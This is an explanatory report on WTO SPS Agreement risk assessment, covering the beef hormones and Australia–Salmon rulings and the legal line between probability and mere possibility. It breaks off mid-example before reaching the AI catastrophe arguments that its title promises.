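# Probability and Mere Possibility in WTO Risk Assessment after Australia–Salmon, and Whether AI Catastrophe Arguments Could Meet the Test

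## The SPS Agreement and its two definitions of risk assessment

Most of the world's governments agree on trade rules and settle trade disputes through the World Trade Organization (WTO). One of its treaties, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, has been in force since 1 January 1995. It covers measures that protect human and animal health ("sanitary") or plant health ("phytosanitary"). For example, a government might keep out a foreign product because the product could bring in a disease that destroys the country's orchards, and the exporting country might reply that the danger is far-fetched. A trade tribunal then has to decide whether the government had adequate scientific grounds, and it asks, among other things, how likely the harm is. The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, which would fall under other trade rules, but this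 report later uses its test as a benchmark for arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Governments negotiated the Agreement in the Uruguay Round of trade talks, alongside a separate agreement that opened up farm trade. According to *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Prévost, 2003), a training course for the United Nations, the negotiators wanted to stop governments from undoing the farm trade concessions by misusing health rules. The WTO Secretariat's introduction to the treaty, reprinted in *International and Regional Trade Law* (Weiler, Cho and colleagues, 2017), describes a health restriction with no real health purpose as a very effective protectionist device that is hard to challenge because of its technical complexity.

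The older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) already had an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". But a government needed that exception only if its rule discriminated between products in a way GATT forbade. As Prévost points out, a rule can treat domestic and foreign goods identically and still protect domestic producers, so the SPS Agreement applies to even-handed rules as well. The European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle covered European and American meat alike, but the United States and Canada could still challenge it under the SPS Agreement.

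A rule falls under the Agreement because of its purpose. It must aim, within the country's own territory, to protect people or animals from dangers in food, or to protect people, animals, plants or the country more generally from pests and diseases. Other health measures fall outside the Agreement. Prévost gives the example of a ban on products containing asbestos.

### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, and only against other members, in a process the newspaper Dawn describes as "entirely government-to-government". A meat exporter shut out of a market therefore has to persuade its own government to take up the case.

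The WTO's *A unique contribution*, an explainer from the mid-2000s, sets out the stages of a dispute. The two governments first have to hold talks for up to 60 days. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, a tribunal of three or occasionally five experts from different countries who do not take instructions from any government. The other side can block the panel only once. The panel reads written arguments, holds two rounds of hearings and shows both sides a draft before it issues its report. Panellists are not usually scientists in the relevant field, so under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement they should seek advice on scientific issues from experts they choose in consultation with the parties.

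Either side may appeal, but only on points of law. The Appellate Body, designed as a standing body of seven members, three of whom hear each case, can uphold, modify or reverse a panel's legal findings but cannot re-examine the evidence. The panel, with help from its experts, decides factual questions such as whether a certain mite can survive a sea voyage in a crate of fruit. What a document must contain to count as a risk assessment is a question of law, and most of the interpretation on that question has come from the Appellate Body.

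A report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, adopts it. Adoption is almost automatic, because a country that wants to block it must persuade every other member, including the one that won the dispute.

The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998) records that the Dispute Settlement Body set up two panels in the beef dispute, one for the United States in May 1996 and one for Canada that October, with the same three people on both. In August 1997 the panels reported that the European Communities (the EU's trade arm at the time) had maintained measures "not based on a risk assessment", contrary to Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, and had broken two further provisions. They recommended that Europe bring the measures into conformity. Europe appealed on 24 September, and three members of the Appellate Body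 heard the parties in November. They ruled on 16 January 1998, after 114 days against a nominal maximum of 90. Their ruling was the first on what a risk assessment has to establish.

The WTO cannot repeal a national law. A government that loses a dispute must say how it intends to comply, and it gets a "reasonable period of time" if it cannot comply immediately. If it still has not complied when that period ends, it has to negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods that the winner exports. If the two sides reach no agreement within 20 days, the winner may ask for permission to impose limited trade sanctions, normally in the same sector as the dispute. A government can therefore keep an unlawful ban if it is willing to provide compensation or face sanctions.

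The Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, because its members' terms had been running out since 2017 and no one had been appointed to replace them. The last member left a year later. The United States objects that the body invented obligations that no WTO member had agreed to. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, and the United States again declined to support it.

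In the meantime, a government that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and so leave the report unadopted. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), counts 26 of these "appeals into the void" up to March 2025. The United States filed one in February 2026 after a panel ruled for China on American tax credits, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). Some WTO members have agreed to send their appeals to arbitrators instead. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, that arrangement reached 62 members and 60.4% of world trade, according to European Commission figures in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

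Governments also bring fewer cases now. METI counts 105 requests for consultations in 2015–2019 and 38 in the following five years. Panels still hear cases, however, and still rely on what the Appellate Body said about risk while it existed. The United States disputes that those rulings have the force of precedent.

### What a government has to show

Article 2.1 of the Agreement gives members the right to take the measures they need to protect life and health, and Article 2.2 sets conditions on that right. A member may apply a measure "only to the extent necessary", must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence".

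Article 5.1 makes the general demand for science more specific. Members must base their measures on an assessment of the risks to people, animals or plants, taking into account the assessment techniques that international organisations have developed. The assessment need only be "as appropriate to the circumstances". This phrase allows some latitude, and governments have since relied on it, but they must still assess the risks.

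Article 5.2 lists what the assessor must take into account:

- the available scientific evidence;
- the processes and production methods behind the product;
- methods of inspection, sampling and testing;
- the prevalence of specific pests or diseases;
- the existence of areas free of them;
- ecological and environmental conditions;
- quarantine or other treatment.

For risks to animals and plants, Article 5.3 adds economic factors: lost production or sales, the cost of controlling or eradicating an outbreak, and the relative cost-effectiveness of other ways to limit the risk. Neither list contains a method for combining the factors or an instruction to put a number on the result.

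These duties matter most for governments that want to be stricter than international standards. Under Article 3.2, a measure is presumed lawful if it conforms to an international standard, such as one set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food. Article 3.3 allows a government to go further if it has a scientific justification or its own risk assessment under Article 5.

Article 5.7 provides an exception that lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the pertinent information it has "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". The government must keep seeking the information needed for a more objective assessment and must review the measure within a reasonable time. Later disputes had to settle what the condition of insufficient evidence means.

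### Two definitions

Paragraph 4 of Annex A gives two definitions of "risk assessment" in one sentence, joined by "or". The kind of danger determines which definition applies.

| | Pests and diseases | Food, drink and animal feed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | A pest or disease that could arrive and take hold in the importing country | Additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in what people or animals consume |
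| What the assessor evaluates | The "likelihood of entry, establishment or spread" | The "potential for adverse effects on human or animal health" |
| Consequences | The "associated potential biological and economic consequences", as a separate item | Effects on health only |
| Role of protective measures | The assessor evaluates likelihood "according to" the measures "which might be applied" | No equivalent wording |

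The pest definition requires more than the food definition. An assessor must evaluate how likely the pest is to enter and establish itself or spread, and separately what damage would follow. The assessor must also take possible safeguards into account, because a beetle is less likely to arrive alive in heat-treated timber than in untreated timber. The food definition has one element, an evaluation of the "potential" for harm, which is a weaker term than "likelihood". In ordinary English, something has the potential to do harm if it can do harm, whereas likelihood is a matter of degree. The Appellate Body gave weight to this difference in both of its 1998 rulings, on beef and on salmon.

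The treaty text does not explain why the two definitions are worded differently. A plausible guess is that the drafters had two kinds of danger in mind. A pest's arrival is an event that may not happen for decades. Residues in food reach consumers in small amounts every day, so the natural scientific question is whether a given dose affects them. The two categories can overlap. Meat that carries a pathogen may threaten the people who eat it, which calls for the food definition, and also the importing country's herds, which calls for the pest definition.

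### Likelihood, severity and the level of protection

Arguments about risk often confuse three things that the Agreement treats separately: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and the "appropriate level of protection", which is the degree of safety a country chooses for itself. Annex A defines this as the level "deemed appropriate by the Member" that takes the measure, and a note adds that many governments call it the "acceptable level of risk". Scientists estimate likelihood and severity, but the level of protection is a political choice, and nothing in the definition prevents a government from choosing zero risk.

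Suppose a country grows walnuts and has never had a certain wood-boring beetle. Its scientists estimate that importing untreated walnuts would give the beetle a 1 in 50 chance of establishing itself each year, which is the likelihood. The severity is the $400 million that growers would lose if it did. The government decides to tolerate a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, which is its level of protection.

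The scientists then assess the safeguards. Inspection at the port would reduce the chance to 1 in 200, which is still too high for the government's chosen level of protection. Fumigation would reduce it to 1 in 2,000, which is low enough. A complete ban would reduce it to zero, but under Article 5.6 a measure may not be "more trade-restrictive than required" to reach the chosen level. If fumigation is feasible and restricts trade significantly less, the ban is unlawful. If the government had chosen zero risk, fumigation would not have been enough and the ban could stand under Article 5.6. Article 5.5 limits the government's choice by forbidding arbitrary distinctions between the levels it applies in different situations if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Walnut exporters could therefore question why the same country admits chestnuts that carry a similar beetle.

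Each of the three can change without the others changing. A new study putting the losses at $4 billion would not make the beetle more likely to arrive. The government might reasonably respond by tolerating less risk, say 1 in 10,000, so severity can properly lead to a stricter measure, but it cannot replace the estimate of likelihood. A report with a detailed account of the walnut industry's ruin, but only a statement that the beetle could arrive, would lack that estimate, whether expressed as 1 in 50 or in a word such as "low" or "moderate". Choosing zero risk would not supply it either, since that choice reflects only how much risk the government will accept.

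## 1998: the hormones ruling and the requirement of an ascertainable risk

Europe had chosen to accept no risk from hormone residues in beef, and the United States and Canada challenged it to show what risk it was guarding against. Farmers give cattle these hormones because the animals grow faster and leaner on the same feed. The dispute concerned six hormones. Cattle and humans produce three of them naturally (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone), and the other three are synthetic (trenbolone, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). In 1981 Europe banned hormones for farm animals, but it let member states keep allowing five of the six for growth promotion while it studied them. It ended that permission in 1988, though vets could still use the natural hormones to treat animals or manage breeding.

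The legislators had motives for the ban besides health. Scott (1999), in *On Kith and Kine (and Crustaceans)*, a paper from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, finds "consumer anxieties and expectations" among the reasons they gave (*Case Study Two*). Animal drug companies challenged the ban in Europe's own court in the *Fedesa* case (1990). The judges asked only whether the legislators had made a manifest error, and declined to weigh the evidence that the hormones were safe. They held that traders could not expect such a ban to rest on "scientific data alone".

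The WTO panel read the definition of a risk assessment for food as requiring two steps: identify any harmful effects of the residues in meat, then evaluate "the potential or probability of occurrence" of those effects. It was willing to assume that Europe had assessments of this kind, but their conclusions went against the ban. In 1988 JECFA, a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, had found that residues of the natural hormones were "unlikely to pose a hazard to human health" if farmers followed good practice. Scientists at a conference that Europe organised in 1995 had reached much the same view. The panel concluded that Europe had shown no "identifiable risk", and that without one it had no basis for a ban.

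Europe's fallback argument was that JECFA had written only "unlikely", so some doubt remained, and Europe was entitled to accept none. The panel answered that science can never rule out harm from any substance, including those that Europe allowed, and that nobody can assess such a doubt. On appeal, Europe argued that "risk" means the potential for harm, so the "mere possibility" of harm is enough and a risk of one in a million justifies a ban. The Appellate Body rejected the claim about mere possibility, which concerns how much evidence a government needs, but accepted most of the one-in-a-million claim, which concerns how large the danger must be.

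### From "potential" to an ascertainable risk

The Appellate Body began with dictionary meanings. "Potential", the word in the food definition, means possibility. "Probability" refers to degrees of likelihood and, in the Appellate Body's view, implies "a higher degree or a threshold" of possibility. The panel had offered the two words as alternatives, which introduced "a quantitative dimension" that the definition lacks. The Appellate Body still let the two-step method stand because it considered the method not substantially wrong.

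This part of the reasoning is weak. An assessor who puts a risk at one in a billion has stated a degree of probability without showing that the risk passes any threshold. The Appellate Body seems to have had the everyday word "probable" in mind, which suggests that something will quite likely happen. Its concern makes more sense if it worried that the panel's wording might lead to a demand for numbers or for risks above a certain size. It was also interpreting only the food definition, and later the same year it set a stricter test for pests and diseases.

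The Appellate Body then turned to the panel's undefined phrases "identifiable risk" and "scientifically identified risk", and saw two possible meanings, one of which was an ascertainable risk. It defended that requirement by asking how a government could ever "know or demonstrate" that a risk exists if the risk is not ascertainable. The treaty does not use the word "ascertainable", but the requirement follows from the duty to base a measure on an assessment, because an assessor has nothing to evaluate if there is no evidence that the risk exists.

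For this reason the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that theoretical uncertainty is not the kind of risk that Article 5.1 requires governments to assess. Such uncertainty always remains, because science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will never do harm. If it counted as a risk under Article 5.1, any government could meet the requirement for any product just by noting that scientists can be wrong.

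The Appellate Body also rejected any requirement that a risk reach a minimum size, which the panel's phrases might have implied. It held that such a requirement "finds no basis in the SPS Agreement". A panel may ask only whether the risk assessment reasonably supports the measure. Europe's one-in-a-million risk was therefore not too small. A country that has chosen zero risk can ban a food over a minute danger, provided it can show that the danger exists and that its level of protection requires a ban.

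Finally, the Appellate Body considered what counts as a risk assessment. The panel had called it a scientific process. The Appellate Body accepted that description if it meant "systematic, disciplined and objective enquiry", but not if it excluded everything that scientists cannot quantify by laboratory methods. Article 5.2 requires assessors to consider production methods and inspection, which cannot be fully studied in a laboratory, and nothing indicates that its list is closed. An assessor may look at the potential for harm "in the real world where people live and work and die".

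Most of the scientists who called the hormones safe had assumed that farmers would use them properly. But some farmers might misuse them, and inspectors might not catch it. The panel had treated such problems as part of "risk management", the political stage that follows the science. The Appellate Body pointed out that the treaty never uses that term, and held that Europe could count the risks of misuse and weak controls in its risk assessment.

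But Europe had not assessed the risks of misuse. It had mostly pointed to the words "good practice" in the studies. A committee of the European Parliament had looked into abuse in the 1980s, but Europe gave the panel none of the original evidence. Only one paper at the 1995 conference dealt systematically with both misuse and control. It set out a framework for analysing the problem but did not investigate what happened at Europe's borders or on American and Canadian farms. The Appellate Body called this, at best, "the beginning of an assessment". A government may thus rely on many kinds of risk, including human misconduct, but it has to investigate each one.

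### Dr Lucier's one in a million

Europe had one number in its favour. Dr Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, gave it at a meeting in February 1997. The panel attached the transcript to its report.

Lucier started from the premise that the oestrogen already circulating in a woman's body causes some cancers. If there is a safe dose, her own oestrogen already exceeds it, so every additional molecule adds a very small amount of risk. He said that about 110,000 of every million women will get breast cancer, and that perhaps several thousand of those cases are related to oestrogens from outside the body, in eggs, meat, plants and fungi. Assuming that people ate 500 grams of meat a day throughout their lives, he estimated that one of the 110,000 cases would come from meat containing oestrogens as a growth promoter, "if used as prescribed".

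Europe's representative multiplied this one-in-a-million risk by the population and got 300 to 350 cancers. Dr Ritter, another adviser, objected that one in a million was the model's upper bound and that the true risk could be zero. Lucier agreed that it lay between zero and one in a million.

In a footnote, the panel wrote that the estimated risk came from all the oestrogen in treated meat, not only the small fraction that farmers had added, and that a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million was "not a scientifically identified risk". Neither point is convincing. Lucier had attributed several thousand cases to outside oestrogens in general and a separate one to growth promotion, which suggests that he did mean the added hormone. And a range that starts at zero may still rest on a positive reason to expect harm, as his did. Europe complained that the panel had distorted his views and was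 in effect demanding that governments quantify their risks.

The Appellate Body took the number more seriously. It calculated that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 people could get cancer in a European Union of 371 million. That figure is on the high side, because it includes men and assumes that everyone eats half a kilo of treated meat a day. The Appellate Body still held that Lucier's opinion could not support the ban. It objected to the evidence behind the opinion, not the size of the risk. Lucier did not claim to have carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. Other scientists had studied those residues and found them safe, and a "single divergent opinion" was not enough to overturn their conclusions.

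### Specific studies and divergent opinion

Europe's other evidence also failed to meet the requirement for specific research. In 1987 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified oestrogens as carcinogenic, androgens (the group that includes testosterone) as probably carcinogenic and progestins (which include progesterone) as possibly carcinogenic. The Appellate Body accepted that this showed "a general risk of cancer". However, the agency had not examined the residues that remain in meat after growth promotion, and the treaty covers harm arising from what is present in the food. This gap mattered because the risk depends on the dose. Dr Liehr, who argued for Europe's delegation that oestradiol might damage genes, had tested it at high doses. He had no data on the low doses found in meat, and he called the idea an "interesting hypothesis".

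There was even less evidence on MGA. Europe argued that MGA resembles progesterone, but submitted no study of how close the resemblance was or of what MGA residues do to people who eat them. The United States and Canada had assessed MGA themselves but refused to hand over the material, calling it confidential. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that there was no risk assessment for MGA at all. Article 5.1 requires the government that restricts trade to base the restriction on a risk assessment, and Europe had banned MGA without the evidence for one. That duty remained Europe's even though its opponents held the missing evidence, which seems harsh.

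In other respects the Appellate Body was easier on governments than the panel had been. The panel had required the scientific conclusion behind the ban to match the conclusion of the assessment, but the Appellate Body required only a "rational relationship" between the two. A government may use an assessment by another country or an international organisation, and it need not prove that its legislators considered the assessment when they voted. It also need not follow the majority of scientists. Responsible governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", and the Appellate Body thought this especially reasonable when the danger is life-threatening and people perceive it as imminent. The United States had taken a similar position in 1994, when it told Congress that the Agreement does not require the "best" science and that scientific certainty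 is rare. A case note in an American law journal, *European Communities restrictions on imports of beef treated with hormones* (1998), reproduces the statement.

The passage on divergent views refers to scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand", and Lucier had made his estimate without doing that research. His opinion seemed to fit in other respects, since he was qualified, the panel had consulted him, and cancer is life-threatening. If he had published a careful study of residues in treated beef and reached the same estimate of one in a million, nothing in the ruling would have disqualified the study for being a minority view or for finding so small a risk.

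### Where the line falls

A risk of any size qualifies but a residual doubt does not, which can seem odd. Suppose scientists have traced how one food additive causes tumours, measured how much of it people eat and put the risk at one in ten million. They have found nothing wrong with a second additive, but a toxicologist says, correctly, that she cannot exclude harm. A country with a zero-risk policy could ban the first under Article 5.1 but not the second, even though the second might turn out to be more dangerous, because the test concerns what a government can show at the time.

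Putting the doubt into numbers does not help. Imagine that researchers follow three million people who eat a certain food and find no one harmed. If the true risk were one in a million, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

So at the usual 95% level of confidence, researchers could report a risk of "0 to 1 in a million" without any reason to think the food harmful. Such a range would express only theoretical uncertainty. Lucier gave the same range, but he based it on a claim about how extra oestrogen adds to a process that already causes cancer. The distinction appears to be between evidence that suggests harm and evidence that merely fails to rule it out.

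Cases near that line are open to argument, such as those where effects appear only at high doses or in a related chemical. The Appellate Body did not explain how much evidence turns a doubt into an ascertainable risk. It did not say on which side of the line Lucier's estimate fell, because it could reject his opinion for lack of specific research.

That requirement for specific research narrows the freedom to act on tiny risks. Nobody could confirm Lucier's figure by counting cancers. In a group of a million women with 110,000 expected cases, chance alone would typically move the total by about 300, so one extra case would be undetectable. Evidence for risks this small has to come from measured residues, knowledge of how the substance acts and a calculation that combines them. The ruling allows such evidence, since it does not confine risk assessment to what scientists can measure directly,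 but someone must have studied the particular substance in the particular food.

### The objection that severity and public values should count

Scott accepts that it is reasonable to ask a government for an objective basis when it claims to be protecting health, but she objects to a fixed threshold. The Appellate Body requires evidence of more than a theoretical risk, from studies of the precise issue, regardless of how severe the possible harm is, how the public feels about risk, or how little people would lose by going without the product. Scott argues that when scientists have shown neither danger nor safety, people can still debate rationally whether to live with the doubt, and science alone cannot settle that debate. Beef hormones are a fair example, since Europe's representative had told the panel's experts that consumers did not choose the risk and had asked whether it was worth taking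 for the sake of the farmers' gain.

The ruling gives severity some weight in its remark about life-threatening and imminent dangers. That remark makes it easier for a government to rely on a minority of scientists, but it does not help a government that can cite no scientist who has investigated the matter. Scott is right that no degree of severity turns a theoretical risk into an ascertainable one.

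The best reply is that everything people eat carries some theoretical uncertainty, so that uncertainty alone gives a government no more reason to ban treated beef than to ban cabbage. If a frightening enough outcome could make up for missing evidence, a government could keep out any import by describing such an outcome, and domestic producers would have a strong incentive to supply the description. Chang (2004), who analyses the economic efficiency of regulation in the hormones dispute, considers the danger of inefficient regulation greatest when domestic industries promote or sustain fears about imported products.

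*Democracy, Science, and Free Trade* (Howse 2000) offers a democratic reply, arguing that rules of this kind may strengthen democratic control of risk because citizens can debate the government's assessment as well as their fears. Howse adds that democracy also requires respect for popular choices that scientists would not have made, provided people knew the facts and explicitly considered the effect on those legitimately concerned. This saves part of Scott's objection. Suppose a parliament published a thorough assessment, debated it honestly and still voted for a ban. Under the 1998 ruling, the ban could stand under Article 5.1 if the assessment had found even a tiny risk, but it would fail, however well informed the voters were, if the assessment had found only that science cannot exclude harm.

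The objection is strongest when the possible harm is grave and specific evidence is hard to get. *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* (2012) proposes that tribunals adjust how strictly they review a measure to the nature of the risk. In *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a commentary on a later dispute, Howse and Horn also doubt whether science should be the arbiter in food safety cases, but they note that a panel has to apply the treaty as it is. The treaty's Article 5.7 makes some provision for missing evidence by allowing provisional measures. Europe told the hormones panel that it was not invoking that article. After losing, it commissioned new studies of the hormones, and in a second dispute it relied on Article 5.7 for five of the six.

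## 1998 to 2000: Australia–Salmon and the rejection of mere possibility

In the hormones ruling, the Appellate Body interpreted only the definition of a risk assessment for food. Nine months later it applied the other definition, for pests and diseases, in a dispute between Canada and Australia over uncooked salmon. The salmon was safe for people to eat, but Australia feared that scraps of it would end up in waterways and infect Australian trout and farmed salmon with diseases it believed were absent from the country.

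The WTO panel report *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998) traces the ban to a quarantine proclamation of February 1975. Australia had previously let in dead salmon and related fish freely, but the proclamation kept them out unless they had undergone a treatment that the Director of Quarantine considered "likely to prevent" the introduction of disease. Australia had no commercial salmon farms then and mainly wanted to protect trout for anglers. Tasmania produced its first commercial Atlantic salmon in 1986–87, and by 1994–95 Australian output had grown from about 20 tonnes to more than 6,000. Under rules issued in 1988, importers could bring in uncanned salmon only if it had spent at least seven hours at 35°C or more. Smoked and canned salmon could therefore enter, but fresh, chilled and frozen salmon could not.

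After talks in 1994, Australia agreed to carry out an import risk analysis, its name for a study of the pest and disease risks of an import. As agreed with Canada and the United States, it started with adult wild Pacific salmon caught in the ocean, which made up 58% of Canada's exports of uncooked salmon.

### From the 1995 draft to the 1996 final report

Australia's quarantine service published a draft report in May 1995. The service noted that traders had moved salmon between continents on a large scale, and that there was no evidence that fish sold as food had ever spread disease. It also set out the chain of events that would have to occur before imported salmon could establish a disease in Australia. It reasoned that the risk would be negligible if one of these events was extremely unlikely or several were fairly unlikely. It concluded that the risk was too small to justify the ban and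 proposed to admit headless, gutted salmon under certain conditions.

A simplified version of such a chain shows why likelihood matters. For a single imported fish:

P(outbreak) = P(the fish is infected) × P(the germ survives processing and transport) × P(it reaches a susceptible fish) × P(the infection takes hold)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The draft projected imports of about 3,000 tonnes a year, or a million fish if each weighs 3 kg. If each of the four steps has a chance of 1 in 100, one fish causes an outbreak with a probability of 1 in 100 million, and Australia can expect one outbreak a century. If each step has a chance of 1 in 10, the probability per fish is 1 in 10,000, and Australia can expect 100 outbreaks a year. Every step is possible in both cases, so an assessor who shows only that each step can happen has not shown which outbreak rate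 to expect.

The draft went out for public comment. A revised version in May 1996 listed options but recommended none of them. The final report, completed in December 1996, identified 24 diseases of concern and said that up to 20 of the organisms responsible might be present in Pacific salmon. According to the report, the probability of a disease becoming established would be low, but if it happened, the economic damage would be severe and Australia would almost certainly never get rid of the disease. The report recommended keeping the ban, and on 13 December the head of the quarantine service agreed.

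The final report gave much more weight than the draft to what scientists did not know. It stated that there would be an "unknown chance" that imported salmon would be infected, and that it was unclear how much confidence any estimate of that chance would deserve. It dropped the draft's figure for the volume of trade and referred only to "commercial quantities of product". It described the chance that scraps of imported fish would reach live ones as probably small, but relied on severity instead of likelihood in concluding that "because of the potential consequences this chance cannot be ignored".

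### What the panel's scientists found missing

Canada took the case to a panel, which appointed four scientists to advise it. Three of them commented on how Australia had assessed the risk but disagreed about what was wrong.

David Burmaster, an American risk consultant, set the most demanding standard. He thought an assessment for a case like this "must use quantitative methods". Neither the draft nor the final report used them, and he considered neither sounder than the other.

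Christopher Rodgers, a fish disease consultant based in Spain, preferred the draft report because it used the data to reach a conclusion about the size of the risk. He told the panel that the final report "does not assign any probabilities that would be needed to reach a conclusion". He accepted that important data were missing, but suggested that a range of expert opinion could substitute for them.

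Marion Wooldridge, of Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory, gave the fullest answer. She said that anyone assessing risk must, at a minimum, define the product and the unwanted outcome, identify the diseases, and set out the pathway from the infected product to the outcome. The assessor must then gather evidence on the probability of each step and evaluate the probability of the whole pathway, in words or numbers, with all of the reasoning open to inspection. She thought the draft had met these requirements but the final report had not.

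Wooldridge also argued that the final report was wrong to consider only whether disease could enter at all once it had found too little data to calculate a probability. The available evidence could still have been used to judge whether the probability was high, low or negligible. She objected to the report's conclusion about an unknown chance because "we can work this out before we undertake a risk assessment". She pointed out that someone can always construct a scenario in which a given disease spreads, however improbable.

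### The three-part test

The panel ruled against Australia in June 1998 without deciding whether the final report counted as a risk assessment, the question that had occupied its scientists. It assumed so because the report contained some statements about probability, such as that a parasite called *Parvicapsula* was very unlikely to become established. The panel then found that the import rule was not based on that assessment. In the panel's view, the rule was in effect a requirement to heat the fish, and the report had not assessed how well heating worked.

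Australia appealed. The WTO Appellate Body's report of the same name (1998), issued that October, corrected the panel on the nature of the measure. The dispute was about the ban on uncooked salmon, not about the heating rules. The panel had never asked whether the ban itself rested on a risk assessment, so the Appellate Body used the panel's factual findings to answer that question. It drew three requirements from the pest and disease definition. A risk assessment must:

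1. identify the diseases that the country wants to keep out, and the biological and economic consequences they might have;
2. evaluate the likelihood that these diseases will enter, become established or spread, and the associated consequences;
3. evaluate the likelihood of entry, establishment or spread according to the measures that the country might apply.

The 1996 report met the identification requirement easily, since its authors had named 24 diseases and described the damage they might do.

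The report failed the requirement to evaluate likelihood. The Appellate Body relied mainly on the panel's finding that the report's emphasis on unknowns had led in places to "general and vague statements of mere possibility". The panel had written that such statements evaluated probability in neither words nor numbers. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have concluded from this that the report was not a risk assessment.

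The report also failed the requirement to compare measures. For each disease, it discussed ways to reduce the risk, such as testing the fish, taking them only from certain waters or heating them. It then listed five policies for salmon as a whole. The strictest would have admitted only heat-treated fish, and the most lenient would have required only that the fish be gutted, in line with international recommendations. But the report did not substantively evaluate how far each policy would reduce the overall risk of disease. Without that comparison, Australia could not tell whether it needed a ban or whether removing heads and guts would be enough.

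The 1996 report was the only risk assessment Australia had put forward, so the ban on ocean-caught Pacific salmon breached Article 5.1. Australia admitted that it had no assessment for the other kinds of Canadian salmon, including all farmed salmon, and did not appeal the panel's finding on them.

### What the evaluation must contain

Australia lost on likelihood because the Appellate Body gave the word its dictionary meaning, "probability". An assessor who concludes only that a disease could enter has not evaluated how probable its entry is. The Appellate Body found support in the code of the Office international des épizooties (OIE), the intergovernmental body for animal health, which defines risk as the probability and magnitude of an adverse event. The OIE's guidelines call for working through the steps by which a disease might arrive, much as the 1995 draft did.

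The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's suggestion that "some" evaluation of likelihood might be enough, because the treaty refers to "the evaluation of the likelihood". This reasoning relies heavily on the word "the", and the Appellate Body did not explain what was wrong with a statement such as the one about *Parvicapsula*, which does express a likelihood. A better reason is that the definition requires an evaluation of how likely a disease is to enter, establish itself or spread, and scattered remarks about a few diseases or a few steps in the chain do not provide one for the import as a whole. The panel had acknowledged that a country might not need to assess all 24 diseases if a proper assessment of one could justify the entire measure. Australia might therefore have done better to assess the most dangerous disease thoroughly than to comment briefly on all 24.

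Canada's insistence on probability alarmed the European Communities, which took it as a demand for quantification. The United States told the panel that in many if not most cases scientists lack the evidence to produce a figure. Canada then agreed that an assessor could describe a risk in words such as "extremely low" or "negligible". The Appellate Body held that an evaluation may use either words or numbers, so Burmaster's stricter standard did not become law.

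The likelihood also does not have to reach any minimum. Australia had inferred from the hormones ruling, which rejected any minimum size of risk, that it did not need to estimate probabilities at all. That does not follow, because an assessor can be required to estimate a probability without being required to find a high one. An assessor who finds that the chance of an outbreak is one in ten million a year has done what Article 5.1 requires.

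The Appellate Body then said that "unknown and uncertain elements" do not release a country from its duty to assess the risk, because Article 5.2 requires assessments to take into account the *available* scientific evidence. New Zealand had shown that this was feasible in 1994, when it assessed the same kind of Canadian salmon with many of the same gaps in the data. Its assessors described the risk in words for most diseases, produced a numerical estimate for one, furunculosis, and consulted experts where published information was lacking. Australia could not rely on the exception for insufficient evidence in Article 5.7 either. It had not invoked that article, and the panel doubted that a rule more than twenty years old could count as provisional.

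The Appellate Body also clarified the panel's confusing remark that a risk assessment "cannot be premised on the concept of 'zero risk'". The European Communities worried that this would stop countries from aiming at zero risk. The Appellate Body replied that evaluating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept are separate tasks. As it had held in the hormones case, the risk must be ascertainable, but a country may still choose to accept none of it. Australia had not chosen zero risk. It described its policy as "very conservative" and aimed at "very low levels" of risk, so it was all the more important to find out how high the risk was.

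### Why food risks have a different test

In a footnote, the Appellate Body explained that it required more than it had in the hormones case because "likelihood" sets a higher standard than "potential", the word in the food definition. The European Communities had argued that the drafters could not have intended one definition to require a higher level of probability than the other, since both can apply to human and animal health. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the wording of the two definitions was too different.

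Australia argued that a risk assessment had to meet only one of the two definitions, and that its report met the weaker one, which covers food and animal feed. Australian fish might eat scraps of imported salmon, so the scraps could arguably count as feed. The panel held that the purpose of the measure decides which definition applies. Australia's purpose was to keep out fish diseases, so it had to evaluate their likelihood.

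Oddly, a government protecting its trout from disease has to evaluate how likely the harm is, while one protecting its citizens from cancer caused by food has to evaluate only the potential for it. Gruszczynski (2006), in *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement*, accepts that the text permits this reading but sees no compelling reason for the difference. The gap is narrower in practice than the wording suggests, since Europe lost the hormones case even under the food definition.

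### Two ways to write about one disease

Imagine a bacterial disease called silver gill, which is present in Canada and absent from Australia. An assessor who stops at mere possibility might write:

> Silver gill occurs in Canadian salmon. We cannot exclude its presence in ocean-caught fish, and little is known about how well the bacterium survives freezing. There is therefore a possibility that imported salmon would introduce the disease, which could devastate Australian fish farms.

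An acceptable qualitative evaluation of the same disease might read:

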